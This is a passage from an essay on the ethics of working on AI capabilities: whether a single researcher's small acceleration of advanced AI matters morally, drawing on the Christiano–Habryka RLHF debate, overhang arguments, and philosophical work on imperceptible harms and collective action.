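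This last argument is weaker than it looks, as Christiano himself pointed out later in the exchange when defending Habryka's estimate. When independent causes push investment up or down, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of the typical size of a change. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each be responsible for $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Several causes can also each have an impact as large as the whole, as with the two founders, neither of whom could have started their company alone.

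Habryka put total AI investment at between $200 billion and $500 billion a year. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining it so broadly, and on that definition he accepted the $10 billion figure, an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

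Habryka thought 8 to 16 weeks was more likely. He believed the new money would go more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful. He also thought ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

The gap between "a few days" and "8 to 16 weeks" exaggerates the disagreement about Christiano himself, because the first figure is for his own work and the second is for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks. If Christiano was responsible for a quarter of four to eight weeks (a share neither of them proposed), his effect was one to two weeks. Even his estimate of a few days is far more than the hour or so an ordinary researcher would contribute in four years.

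Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who could have replaced Christiano. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety. He thought that if someone had convinced Schulman that RLHF would mainly help companies make money, Schulman wouldn't have worked on it either. In most discussions of replacement, people assume that the substitute doesn't share the first person's doubts, but that isn't safe to assume when both would respond to the same argument.

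A few weeks after the post, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as evidence that RLHF mattered a great deal. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney is therefore weak evidence about how well a carefully trained chatbot could have done without RLHF.

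Nobody in the discussion measured how RLHF affected the date, and Christiano admitted he hadn't thought much about his one-to-four-week figure. But both men thought ChatGPT mattered mainly because of how investors and rival companies reacted to it, and a formula that counts researchers leaves that reaction out.

Their figures also give a rough idea of how much a successful fundraiser speeds up AI. If an extra $10 billion in 2023 brought AI forward by a week, an extra $100 million brought it forward by an hour and 40 minutes, about six times as much as an ordinary researcher did in a year. That holds only if the money would otherwise have been spent outside AI. The same sum would probably do less now, because companies spend so much more.

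One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano said in his defence, then his work on it did no good either. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that in most of science and engineering it is the main effect anything has. This is fair, but it applies to harm as well. If he deserves credit for giving safety researchers the method early, he also bears some responsibility for companies getting it early.

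### When a delay makes later progress faster

Christiano had another reason to think holding back RLHF would have achieved little. If people stop improving AI systems, they may keep building up the means to improve them, and progress will be faster when they start again. People in the field call this build-up an "overhang".

Suppose an AI system's ability equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and both start at 1. Computing power doubles every year, and one discovery would double the efficiency. If somebody makes the discovery today, ability is 2 today, 4 after one year and 8 after two. If nobody makes it for a year, ability climbs gradually to 2 and then jumps to 4 on the day of the discovery. It still reaches 8 after two years. The late discovery delayed level 2 by a year but didn't delay level 8.

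The formula at the start gave a different result because it assumes that each step in AI research depends on the one before, so saving a minute today makes advanced AI arrive a minute earlier. In the chip example, computing power grows at the same rate whatever the researchers do. Real progress is probably a mixture of the two, where a discovery will move later dates if many others build on it but may not if companies can add it at any time.

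Christiano considered money and public awareness as well as chips. He argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly when they found out what it could do. He also thought it would be much better for the first AI capable of transforming society to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A company that has spent only $1 billion can quickly spend ten times as much, and may build a far more powerful system before anyone has learned to control the last one. He expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work once they had systems that were close to being dangerous. He thought these effects together would cancel out most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

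If he is right about the jump, a person who delays AI could even make it more dangerous. But an adviser to 80,000 Hours who made a similar argument about spending pointed out that moving early has limited benefits. Some safety research doesn't need the most capable models, and the number of people doing safety research grows to some extent whatever the models can do.

Another adviser thought that some of this research simply takes a long time. Suppose a safety problem would take 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study, but 10 years with it, and that humanity has only five years after advanced AI arrives before somebody causes a catastrophe. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those five years. The other half would take them ten years before advanced AI arrives, so speeding up AI can remove time that no amount of later work will replace.

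In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a direct reply to Christiano, the AI safety company Conjecture argues that advancing AI does much more harm than it may appear to when people say that others would soon do the same work or that the work prevents an overhang. Conjecture also thinks a merely plausible argument isn't a good enough reason to advance AI.

The overhang argument is strongest for a technical improvement that investors never notice, because companies will buy the same number of chips with or without it. It is much weaker for something like ChatGPT. If a product persuades companies to build data centres they would not otherwise have built, then without that product, the chips in those data centres would not have been available when the next discovery came.

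## Why a very small effect may still count

Anyone who relies on the smallness claim also needs premise 3, which says that such a small difference may be ignored. The rough figure for one researcher in a field of 10,000 was 16 minutes of acceleration a year, which is tiny but not zero. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people may treat such effects as zero.

### Size illusions and stolen beans

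Glover thinks the scale of a problem often misleads people about the value of what they can do. A gift that saves one life in a famine does as much good as saving a life anywhere else, however many people it doesn't reach. Someone who concludes that the gift is pointless because the famine will continue is making a mistake that Glover calls a size illusion. About 1,800 people die around the world in 16 minutes, even though speeding up AI by that amount seems negligible compared with the decades people have spent developing it.

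Some effects are small whatever they are compared with. Glover imagines using an electric heater during a power shortage, when everyone has been asked to save electricity. This might leave the whole community without power for a hundredth of a second longer. An election has what he calls an absolute threshold, because one more vote either changes the winner or changes nothing. Using the heater always has an effect, but one below a discrimination threshold, the point at which people can notice a difference.

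Glover tells a story to show that effects too small to notice still count. In it, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts. They tie up the villagers and find 100 baked beans on each plate. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). But every villager has again lost a whole lunch, and each bandit has eaten 100 beans.

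Glover's answer is the principle of divisibility. When harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm. If 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each one causes a hundredth of it.

In the story, this fraction equals the difference each bandit makes. If one bandit had stayed at home, each villager would have kept one bean, for a total of 100 beans. An equal share doesn't always match the marginal effect. For the researcher, the equal share was 53 minutes and the marginal effect was only 16.

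Glover also allows an exception to his principle. If only one person in the country ignores the appeal to save electricity, the small effects never add up to anything people notice, and he is inclined to say that this person does no harm. That exception won't help many AI researchers, since thousands of others do the same kind of work.

### Chances and pains too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls it a mistake in moral mathematics to ignore small chances and small effects when they affect very many people. His first example is voting in a large, closely contested American state, where one estimate put the chance of a single vote deciding a presidential election at about one in 100 million. There were about 200 million Americans at the time, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the average benefit that each American would get from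 that candidate's victory. Voting was therefore worthwhile if this average benefit was more than half the burden of going to vote.

Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, though it may be sensible to ignore the same chance of killing one person. Small chances also add up when they are repeated. If 100 reactors each have 1,000 parts, and each part has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, there will be a catastrophe about every ten days.

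Very small effects are a harder case than very small chances, because many people find it plausible that a benefit nobody can notice is not a benefit. Parfit imagines 1,000 wounded men suffering from terrible thirst in a desert, and 1,000 people who each have a pint of water. The people with water can pour their pints into a cart that will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice once he has had a reasonable amount to drink.

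If an unnoticeable change can't make thirst less painful, neither the 101st pint nor any pint after it does any good. It seems to follow that the men are in as much pain after a whole pint each as after a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that pain can become slightly less bad without the sufferer noticing. For example, a man may mind his thirst a little less, or want it to stop a little less strongly.

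Parfit makes the same point about harm. In his example, each of 1,000 torturers used to turn a switch 1,000 times, causing one victim severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the 1,000 victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but the victims suffer exactly as much as before. He thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

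Parfit is less sure about a torturer who acts alone. The victims are already in pain from natural causes, and he makes it worse by an amount that none of them can notice. Parfit is inclined to think that this is wrong too, but he knows many people who disagree. He therefore prefers to condemn the 1,000 torturers for what they do together, which raises separate questions about groups.

### The twenty-fifth chicken

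In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan doesn't believe pain can be unnoticeable, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. Instead, he thinks small contributions matter because any one of them might trigger a large harm.

His main example is a butcher who orders chickens from a factory farm in crates of 25. The butcher doesn't react to each sale, but orders another crate whenever 25 chickens have been sold. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away. If exactly 75 people buy one, the butcher orders three crates, and any one of them could have prevented the third. A customer who has no idea how many others will come has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group of the second kind. The expected harm is therefore

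1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken.

On average, a butcher who orders chickens by the crate still orders one chicken for each customer, whatever the crate size. Larger crates make it less likely that a purchase triggers an order, but they make the order proportionally larger.

Kagan accepts that the answer changes if the customer has better information. A customer who knows for certain that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken also knows that a 67th purchase will not affect the order. Kagan thinks a consequentialist has no objection to that purchase, leaving aside any influence on other people.

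AI companies release models on particular dates, so their work can have triggers too. Suppose a company releases models only once every three months, and one engineer's work makes the next model ready 16 minutes sooner. The model will probably come out on the same day. But there is about a 1 in 8,200 chance that it will be ready for a release date it would otherwise have missed, and then it comes out three months sooner, so the expected acceleration is still 16 minutes.

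### When a buffer absorbs the effect

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), the philosopher Mark Budolfson argues that people often know much more than Kagan's customer. He imagines Richard, who sells paper T-shirts that say "HOORAY FOR CONSEQUENTIALISM!" Richard prints 20,000 a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. He will print 25,000 next month if and only if he sells more than 18,000 this month.

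The sale that triggers the larger print run adds 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to add one shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being decisive. But sales have never come close to 18,001. If they follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that one purchase is decisive is about 1 in 80 billion, so its expected effect is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

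Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers. Some meat expires at each stage, and sellers turn it into dog food or animal feed. Even buffers smaller than Richard's, if they are reliable, make it very unlikely that one customer changes how many animals a farmer raises. The expected effect of one act can therefore be far smaller than the average effect of all such acts.

He is right that Kagan's calculation doesn't work everywhere. But a buffer that makes one person's choice pointless may also make a large group's choice pointless. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the best reasons for one consequentialist not to bother apply equally to consequentialists as a group. If 1,000 people stopped buying Richard's shirts, he would still print 20,000. A buffer can also change over time. If Richard starts basing his print runs on average sales over the previous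 year, each purchase will slightly raise the number he prints later.

An engineer who wants to use Budolfson's argument has to know where the buffer is. Someone who finishes a task two weeks before a fixed release date, with nothing else to do, probably doesn't bring the release forward. But most employers would give the engineer another task. Over a career, some work will fall where there is no buffer, and few people could predict which. A person who knows that their team is holding up a release should expect their effect to be much larger than average.

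### When no single act is the trigger

Kagan's argument also requires a trigger. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which increases the current too little for the victim to feel, and argues that such a machine is impossible. The victim reports no pain with every switch off and agony with all of them on. If someone turns on the switches one at a time and asks how he feels after each, his answer must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a difference that he can feel.

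The philosopher Julia Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, uses a version of Parfit's desert example with 10,000 men and 10,000 pints of water. Each pint, shared among the men, gives each of them only about a drop, which seems too little to change how anyone feels. She still thinks each person has a reason to add a pint, but that philosophers need a better explanation of that reason.

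In *No Free Lunch*, Zach Barnett (not Matthew Barnett, the co-founder of Mechanize) summarises Julia Nefsky's objections to Kagan. If Kagan's argument is simply that many changes of zero can't add up to a large change, it treats a vague boundary as sharp. Similar reasoning would prove that losing one particular hair makes a man bald. If the argument depends on what the victim says, it assumes that his answers perfectly match his sensations, which they may not.

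Barnett tries to show, without relying on either assumption, that a drop of water can matter. He imagines a staircase with 10,000 steps and one thirsty traveller on each. The bottom step has a canteen containing one drop, the next has two drops, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller at the bottom proposes that she move to the top and everybody else move down one step. She would gain almost a pint, and the others would lose only one drop each.

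If losing a drop never makes anyone's thirst worse, the move would reduce the travellers' total suffering. But each step would still have one traveller, with the same canteens as before. If they all experience thirst in the same way, it is hard to see how swapping places could reduce the total. Barnett concludes that one drop must sometimes make a difference. His argument is more convincing than Kagan's because it doesn't require anyone to find the decisive drop or to notice it.

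In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (2024), Nye, Youngman and Williams argue that the strength of a person's reason to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefit. They imagine a worker who can help to organise a union on either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organisers. It has an even chance of getting all three without the worker, and otherwise will get none, so the worker's help would make no difference. The night shift needs four organisers, and the worker has an even chance of persuading three others to join. The worker has the same chance of being part of a successful effort on either shift, but could be decisive only on the night shift. Nye and colleagues think the worker should obviously choose the night shift.

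They also deny that this approach needs sharp triggers, since people can use expected value when the probabilities and harms are vague. They don't answer Budolfson in detail, but say other philosophers have done so successfully.

This debate gives little support to premise 3. Budolfson and Nefsky both start from cases in which people seem to have a duty to contribute, and argue that expected value doesn't explain that duty. Their objections help the engineer only if premise 1 is true and an act counts against a person only through the difference it makes.

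### What 16 minutes might be worth

AI could also cause deaths, which people would certainly notice, unlike one drop of water more or less. A small change in the date of advanced AI could change who dies, even if nobody could ever trace a particular death to a particular researcher.

Assume that delaying advanced AI by a year would reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, because people would use the time to make it safer. Sixteen minutes is about 0.00003 of a year. If 8 billion people are alive and each minute of delay helps equally, a delay of 16 minutes saves

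0.00003 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 2,400 expected lives.

If a researcher brought AI forward by 16 minutes, the chance that everybody would die would rise by about three in 10 million. The 2,400 deaths are an expected number, and almost certainly nobody would die as a result of the researcher's work. Each person might reasonably ignore such a small risk to themselves, but the researcher would be imposing it on 8 billion people, and Parfit's point about the nuclear engineer applies.

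Delay could also cost lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a delay of 16 minutes would cost

0.00003 × 30 million = 900 lives.

Under both assumptions, bringing AI forward by 16 minutes causes 2,400 expected deaths and prevents 900, for a net loss of 1,500 lives. If a year's delay would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected deaths caused fall to 240, and bringing AI forward saves a net 660 lives. The two effects balance when a year's delay reduces the risk by 0.375 percentage points, because 0.375 per cent of 8 billion people is 30 million, the number of lives saved by bringing AI forward a year.

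Reducing an acceleration from 16 days to 16 minutes shrinks both its harms and its benefits, but doesn't change which is larger. So a researcher who thinks that speeding AI up by a year would be terrible can't conclude that speeding it up by 16 minutes is fine, unless the small change has some different kind of effect.

These numbers are only examples, and they don't account for replacement. If other people would do half of the work anyway, the net loss of 1,500 falls to 750. The numbers also depend on the assumption that an advance made 16 minutes sooner brings everything after it forward by 16 minutes, which may be false if there is an overhang. But the expected loss would have to fall by a factor of more than 1,000 to reach about one life, and most people don't regard one life as negligible.

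Harm may deserve less weight when it is spread thinly across many people. Barnett finds it attractive to think that giving one thirsty traveller a whole pint matters more than giving 10,000 travellers a drop each, even if both relieve the same amount of suffering. Someone who agrees could largely discount the inconvenience to everybody of having 16 minutes less to prepare for a change at work. But this reasoning wouldn't apply to the 900 people in the example who die before a cure arrives, since each of them loses a great deal.

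### Whether sooner is better

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questions whether the risk from accelerating AI matters more than the delay to cures from slowing it, as people who worry about acceleration usually assume. He considers mainly the interests of people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will eventually die without some radical advance in medicine, so even a dangerous attempt to build superintelligence might give them longer lives on average.

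Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it would raise their life expectancy as long as they had more than a 2.9 per cent chance of surviving (40 ÷ 1,400).

About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay would lose roughly that share of the benefit. If success is already very likely, waiting a year is worthwhile when it reduces the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom's own models include the pace of safety research and the quality of people's lives. Under many sets of assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

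The answer changes if future people count equally. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay would only make them wait. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself argued that, for a utilitarian who counts future people, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize argues more directly for speed. He stresses what people alive today would lose if cures and higher living standards came later, and he doubts that slowing AI would make it much safer. If he is right about safety, the 900 lives in the example matter more than the 2,400, and an engineer who brings AI forward by 16 minutes does some good.

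Neither Barnett's nor Bostrom's argument supports premise 3. If each month of delay causes millions of deaths, a minute of delay causes some deaths too. An engineer persuaded by either argument could reasonably take the job because faster AI is better, but not because a small acceleration doesn't matter morally.

### Counting gains and losses in the same way

People who join AI companies to make AI safer often hope to reduce the risk by a very small amount. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post that advised software engineers against these jobs, one extra researcher was unlikely to improve the odds substantially. But an improvement that seems insubstantial can still be important. If one researcher reduced the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, that would be a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, or 800,000 expected lives.

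Anyone who counts that gain must also count a loss of the same size. If a year's delay reduces the risk by one point, bringing AI forward by 3.65 days increases it by 0.01 points. Christiano guesses that his work brought powerful AI forward by a few days, which would have increased the risk by about that much. He could still have done much more good than harm, but only if he reduced the risk by more than that in other ways.

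For an ordinary researcher, the comparison is more favourable. Sixteen minutes of acceleration increases the risk by 0.00003 points, so a safety gain of 0.01 points would be more than 300 times larger. The adviser to 80,000 Hours could therefore be right that a junior employee's skills would probably do more good than their work did harm. But an employee can't count a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing extinction as a reason to take the job and then dismiss smaller chances of causing it because they are small.

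Critics of AI companies also can't say that an engineer's 16 minutes matter and then dismiss a safety researcher's contribution just because it is unlikely to change the outcome.

### Whether the chances are too uncertain to act on

A more cautious defender of premise 3 could say that nobody should act on probabilities like three in 10 million when they come from guesses. A nuclear engineer can test parts and count failures, but nobody can test how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction, and the true figure might be far from one percentage point.

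One version of this worry applies to almost everything people do. *The Cluelessness Objection* discusses the problem that the long-run consequences of any act are mostly unknown. Even saving a child's life could have terrible effects centuries later. The usual reply is to rely on expected value, and to separate effects that people have some evidence about from those nobody could foresee. If the unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, they give no reason to ignore the foreseeable ones. With AI, however, some of the disagreement is about foreseeable effects, such as whether people would use extra time well.

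Some philosophers think that weak evidence doesn't justify a precise probability. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a forum post on the philosopher Adam Elga's work, gives his example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, so on this view a reasonable person might give a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent, instead of a single number.

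Elga objects that using ranges of probabilities can lead people to make bad choices. Suppose one bet pays $15 if the next object is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if someone's probability for toothpaste ranges from 10 to 80 per cent, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the view seems to allow them to turn down both.

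A range may still be the most honest way to describe the effect of delay. Perhaps a year's delay could reduce the risk by one percentage point, or increase it by half a point because of an overhang. If the figure of 900 lives stays the same, the effect of bringing AI forward by 16 minutes ranges from 1,500 expected lives lost to 2,100 saved. Someone who gives the first estimate a 60 per cent chance of being right and the second 40 per cent would expect a net loss of only 60 lives (0.6 × 1,500 − 0.4 × 2,100).

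Uncertainty can make the expected effect much smaller because possible benefits cancel possible harms. But the expected harm is still substantial for someone who is fairly sure that faster AI is worse. If that person is 90 per cent confident in the first estimate, the expected loss is 1,140 lives.

These totals can make ordinary work sound monstrous. Nye and colleagues report a similar complaint from Nefsky, who thinks that judging acts by their expected effects would wrongly condemn an occasional drive to a hike, or a single flight to Italy, by someone who otherwise causes very few emissions. They reply that a strong moral reason against an act doesn't always make it wrong. Whether it is wrong may also depend on whether people should blame someone for it. A researcher could therefore take a job despite a serious reason to refuse it without being comparable to someone who knowingly kills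 1,500 people.

Other reasons could outweigh that one, but they may need to be strong. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, a researcher would have to donate $7.5 million a year to offset 1,500 expected deaths.

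## What follows when many people reason the same way

The estimate that one researcher speeds AI up by 16 minutes a year assumes that the other 9,999 keep working. Each of them can correctly make the same estimate about themselves. But if all 10,000 stopped for a year, the field would lose the whole year's progress, even though their individual estimates add up to only about 110 days.

The difference comes from diminishing returns. In the *L*ᵃ model with *a* at 0.3, each researcher's work matters more as others leave. The field loses 16 minutes of progress when the first researcher leaves for the year and 23 days when the last remaining researcher does. When researchers calculate their own marginal effects, each assumes they are the first to leave.

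| Researchers who stop for a year | Progress lost | Their separate marginal effects added up |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.4 days | 11 days |
| 5,000 | 69 days | 55 days |
| 9,000 | 182 days | 99 days |
| 10,000 | 365 days | 110 days |

The two totals are close unless a large part of the field stops. For a group of 1,000, the individual figure is therefore a fair guide, and 16 minutes looks small mainly because it is one person's share of about 11 days. The bottom rows are the least reliable, since nobody knows how quickly a few hundred people could advance AI with everyone else's chips.

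Replacement can hide a much larger effect. Suppose that 200 people outside the field could do the work equally well and would each take a vacant post. If one researcher refuses to work, an outsider fills the post and the field loses nothing, so each researcher can correctly calculate that their own marginal effect is zero. But if 1,000 researchers refuse, 800 posts stay empty and the field loses about nine days of progress in a year.

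A person deciding alone still controls only one post, so it isn't obvious why the nine days should affect their decision.

### If everybody did it

The most familiar way to argue that the nine days matter is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Matuschak applied this test to the rule that inventing an AI interface is fine if its purpose seems low-risk, such as reading, and the idea seems highly beneficial. He thought that if everyone followed this rule, they would probably displace jobs at an unprecedented rate over the next decade. But a rule against ever inventing tools that displace jobs would have prohibited the steam engine and the personal computer.

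He settled on a rule against tools that are likely to displace jobs much faster than retraining, new service jobs and social safety nets can cope with, but complained that nobody could apply it without clairvoyance. He did firmly decide to avoid any AI application that would plausibly displace many workers directly, at least until safety nets improved or something else eased his concerns. That ruled out self-driving cars, which he worried could quickly displace 2 to 3 per cent of American workers. He disliked this conclusion because of the number of people who die in car accidents.

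Glover had already objected that the answer to "what if everybody did that?" depends on how a person describes what they are doing. An engineer could be "working on AI" or "taking a job that somebody equally good would otherwise take". If everybody worked on AI, it would advance extremely quickly, but food production would stop. The second description already includes the claim that refusing would change nothing, so an engineer who applies the test to it ends up with the answer they started with. Fanciullo makes a similar point about Kantians in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to adopt, and everyone could, without contradiction, adopt the principle of not contributing when contributing would make no difference.

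The test can also rule out harmless acts. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, points out that if everyone in her city walked down the same quiet street at once, people would be crushed. This gives her no reason to avoid the street, because there is no such crowd. Many people do already work on AI, so an engineer can ask what they cause together instead of imagining what would happen if everyone did the same work.

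### What people do together

Parfit thought that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, none of the 1,000 researchers is excused by having a marginal effect of zero, because together they bring AI forward by nine days a year. But they can't infer from this what any one of them would achieve by leaving.

*What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (Pinkert 2015) illustrates the problem with two factory owners, Ann and Ben, on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 workers. Both factories release waste that kills all the fish and ruins a fishing community of 100 people downstream, though the waste from either one would be enough to do this. If only one owner switched to a clean process, that factory couldn't compete and its workers would lose their livelihoods too. If both switched, everyone would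 keep their livelihood.

If both owners pollute, 200 people have a livelihood. The number falls to 100 if only one pollutes and rises to 300 if neither does. Ann and Ben would each pollute regardless of what the other did, and they both know this. If only one of them stopped polluting, 100 more people would lose their livelihoods.

Kagan thinks Ann and Ben both act rightly, since each knows that switching alone wouldn't help. He also thinks such cases are rare. Pinkert disagrees on both points. He gives the example of a rich warlord who buys weapons for child soldiers. The number the warlord buys depends mostly on his strategy and on how many children he can find, so a dealer who refuses to sell to him knows that another will.

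Pinkert thinks Ann is at fault for being prepared to pollute even if Ben produced cleanly. He doesn't say that she should switch alone. If she were willing to follow Ben's example, he could save the fishing community by switching, and it would be wrong for him not to. On this view, people must do what is best given how others actually behave, and also be ready to do what would be best if others behaved differently.

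By this standard, an engineer who stays at an AI company only because too few colleagues would leave differs from one who would stay even if most of them left, though both may do the same work. Pinkert's proposal explains what is wrong with the second engineer without asking the first to make a pointless sacrifice. But engineers can easily meet this standard in private. Ten thousand of them could each be sincerely willing to stop if the others did, never mention it, and keep working for years.

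### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky doubts that belonging to a group is enough to give someone a reason to act. In her desert example, 10,000 people each have a pint of water they could give to thirsty men. Suppose one of them asks what use one more pint would be. Saying that they would be doing their part to relieve the men's thirst doesn't answer the question, because they are asking whether the pint plays any part in that. If the point is only to show concern, they could hold up a banner and keep the water. Similarly, an engineer who resigns only to express solidarity with people AI might harm could publish a message and keep the job.

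In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo thinks that adding a pint of water can be useful even if it makes no difference by itself. It could help if it could be part of what relieves the men's thirst, and if there is a real possibility that they will get relief and a real possibility that they won't, partly because too few people added water.

She contrasts this with a driver who puts money in a parking meter that is already paid until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. A police officer later sees time left on the meter and doesn't write a ticket. The driver's money was part of the reason the officer didn't write one, but it didn't help, because there was never any risk of a ticket for lack of money in the meter.

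Refusing a job could help to slow AI in Nefsky's sense, even if the company filled the post the next day. It would help only if people could slow AI by refusing in large enough numbers, and if it is possible both that enough of them will refuse and that too few will.

In Fanciullo's main objection, the other 9,999 people are replaced by a single machine that will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding a pint now seems pointless, but it appears to meet all of Nefsky's conditions. She could reply that a machine doesn't act, so if the men go thirsty, it can't be because too few people acted. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines with a pint each, each as likely to release its water as a person would be. It would be strange if one person's pint were useful when the rest of the water came from people but useless when it came from machines.

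This is a good argument against that reply, but Nefsky could instead accept that the pint helps when there are 9,999 separate machines, which would leave the single machine as the only awkward example. Fanciullo admits the thought that the pint could help is only somewhat weaker with separate machines than in the original case.

A bigger gap for an engineer with a job offer is that Nefsky's conditions show when a person has a reason to refuse, but not how strong that reason is. Nye and colleagues would make its strength proportional to the expected benefit of refusing, so there would be no reason to refuse if doing so were certain to change nothing. If Nefsky is right that there is still some reason, the engineer needs to know whether it outweighs a year's salary or the good they might do with the job.

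Fanciullo proposes instead that people are obligated to adopt an attitude that would make their acts matter. This is close to Pinkert's view, since Ben's choice starts to matter once Ann is willing to follow him.

### Choosing for everyone who thinks alike

Some decision theorists would question the 16-minute figure's assumption that everyone else's behaviour stays the same whatever this person decides. In one example, two copies of the same computer program run in separate rooms, and each chooses "stop" or "go". Each gets three points if both choose "stop" and one point if both choose "go". If they choose differently, the one that chooses "go" gets four points and the other gets none.

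A copy gains a point by choosing "go", whatever the other copy does. But the copies are identical, so they will make the same choice, and will score three each if they choose "stop" or one each if they choose "go". On this reasoning, each copy should choose "stop", as if it were choosing for both. Causal decision theorists disagree, pointing out that neither copy can affect the other, so each should choose "go" even though both will then score less.

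People who share the same worries and have read the same arguments may tend to reach the same decision, even though they aren't copies of one another. Suppose that 500 other researchers think much as you do, and that your refusal is a sign that each of them is two percentage points more likely to refuse, which makes ten extra refusals on average. If each refusal withholds a year's work, these ten and your own delay AI by about 2.9 hours, compared with 16 minutes for yours alone. If all 500 were certain to decide as you do, the delay would be about five and a half days. Nobody has a good way to estimate how strong these correlations are, so the theory is more useful for identifying the question than for answering it.

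Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, considered whether this kind of reasoning means that Anthropic should stop developing advanced AI. It might, if every developer should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. He objects that some developers seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. They aren't reasoning in the same way, so if Anthropic decided to stop, that wouldn't be evidence that they would stop too. He adds that under some theories, a company might still have to follow the policy those developers would choose if they had wiser views, but he finds that less natural.

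For an individual researcher, this objection only makes the group smaller. The calculation now leaves out people who are enthusiastic about fast progress and counts the 500 who are worried. If all 500 refuse, AI is delayed by five and a half days, even if the other 9,500 would never consider refusing. The enthusiasts weaken the case only if they can fill the empty posts or do the missing work.

A worried researcher also has to consider everything the group would do if its members took the jobs. If many of the 500 would work on safety, their refusal leaves AI companies with less safety research and with staff who are less worried on average. Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic even though he thinks companies like it are building a technology with at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks it can be right for some people to work on safety even at a company that does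 more harm than good. So the best policy for everyone who thinks alike may be to join if they would reduce the danger more than they add to it, which again requires each person to estimate their own impact.

### Mice, vaccines and plane tickets

Economists have tested how people behave when they can tell themselves that their choice won't matter. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each if they agreed to the killing of healthy mice. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. When each participant decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 per cent took the money.

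Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each person still received €10 for choosing to kill, but a single such choice killed all eight mice. This time 58.6 per cent took the money, and every mouse died. The mice were unwanted laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as the participants learned afterwards, so the experiment saved some of them.

A person in a group could save the mice only if all seven others turned down the money. Since 41.4 per cent turned it down, the chance that all seven others would was 0.414⁷, or about 1 in 480. Participants generally thought the chance was much higher, and those who thought it was low were more likely to take the money.

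Using a model of these choices, Falk and colleagues estimate that the death of eight mice was as bad for the average participant as losing about €71. A 1 in 480 chance of preventing that is worth about 15 cents, so a participant with average feelings about mice who cares only about consequences will take the €10. If everyone in the group reasons this way, the mice die and each person gets €10, though each would have paid about €71 to save the mice.

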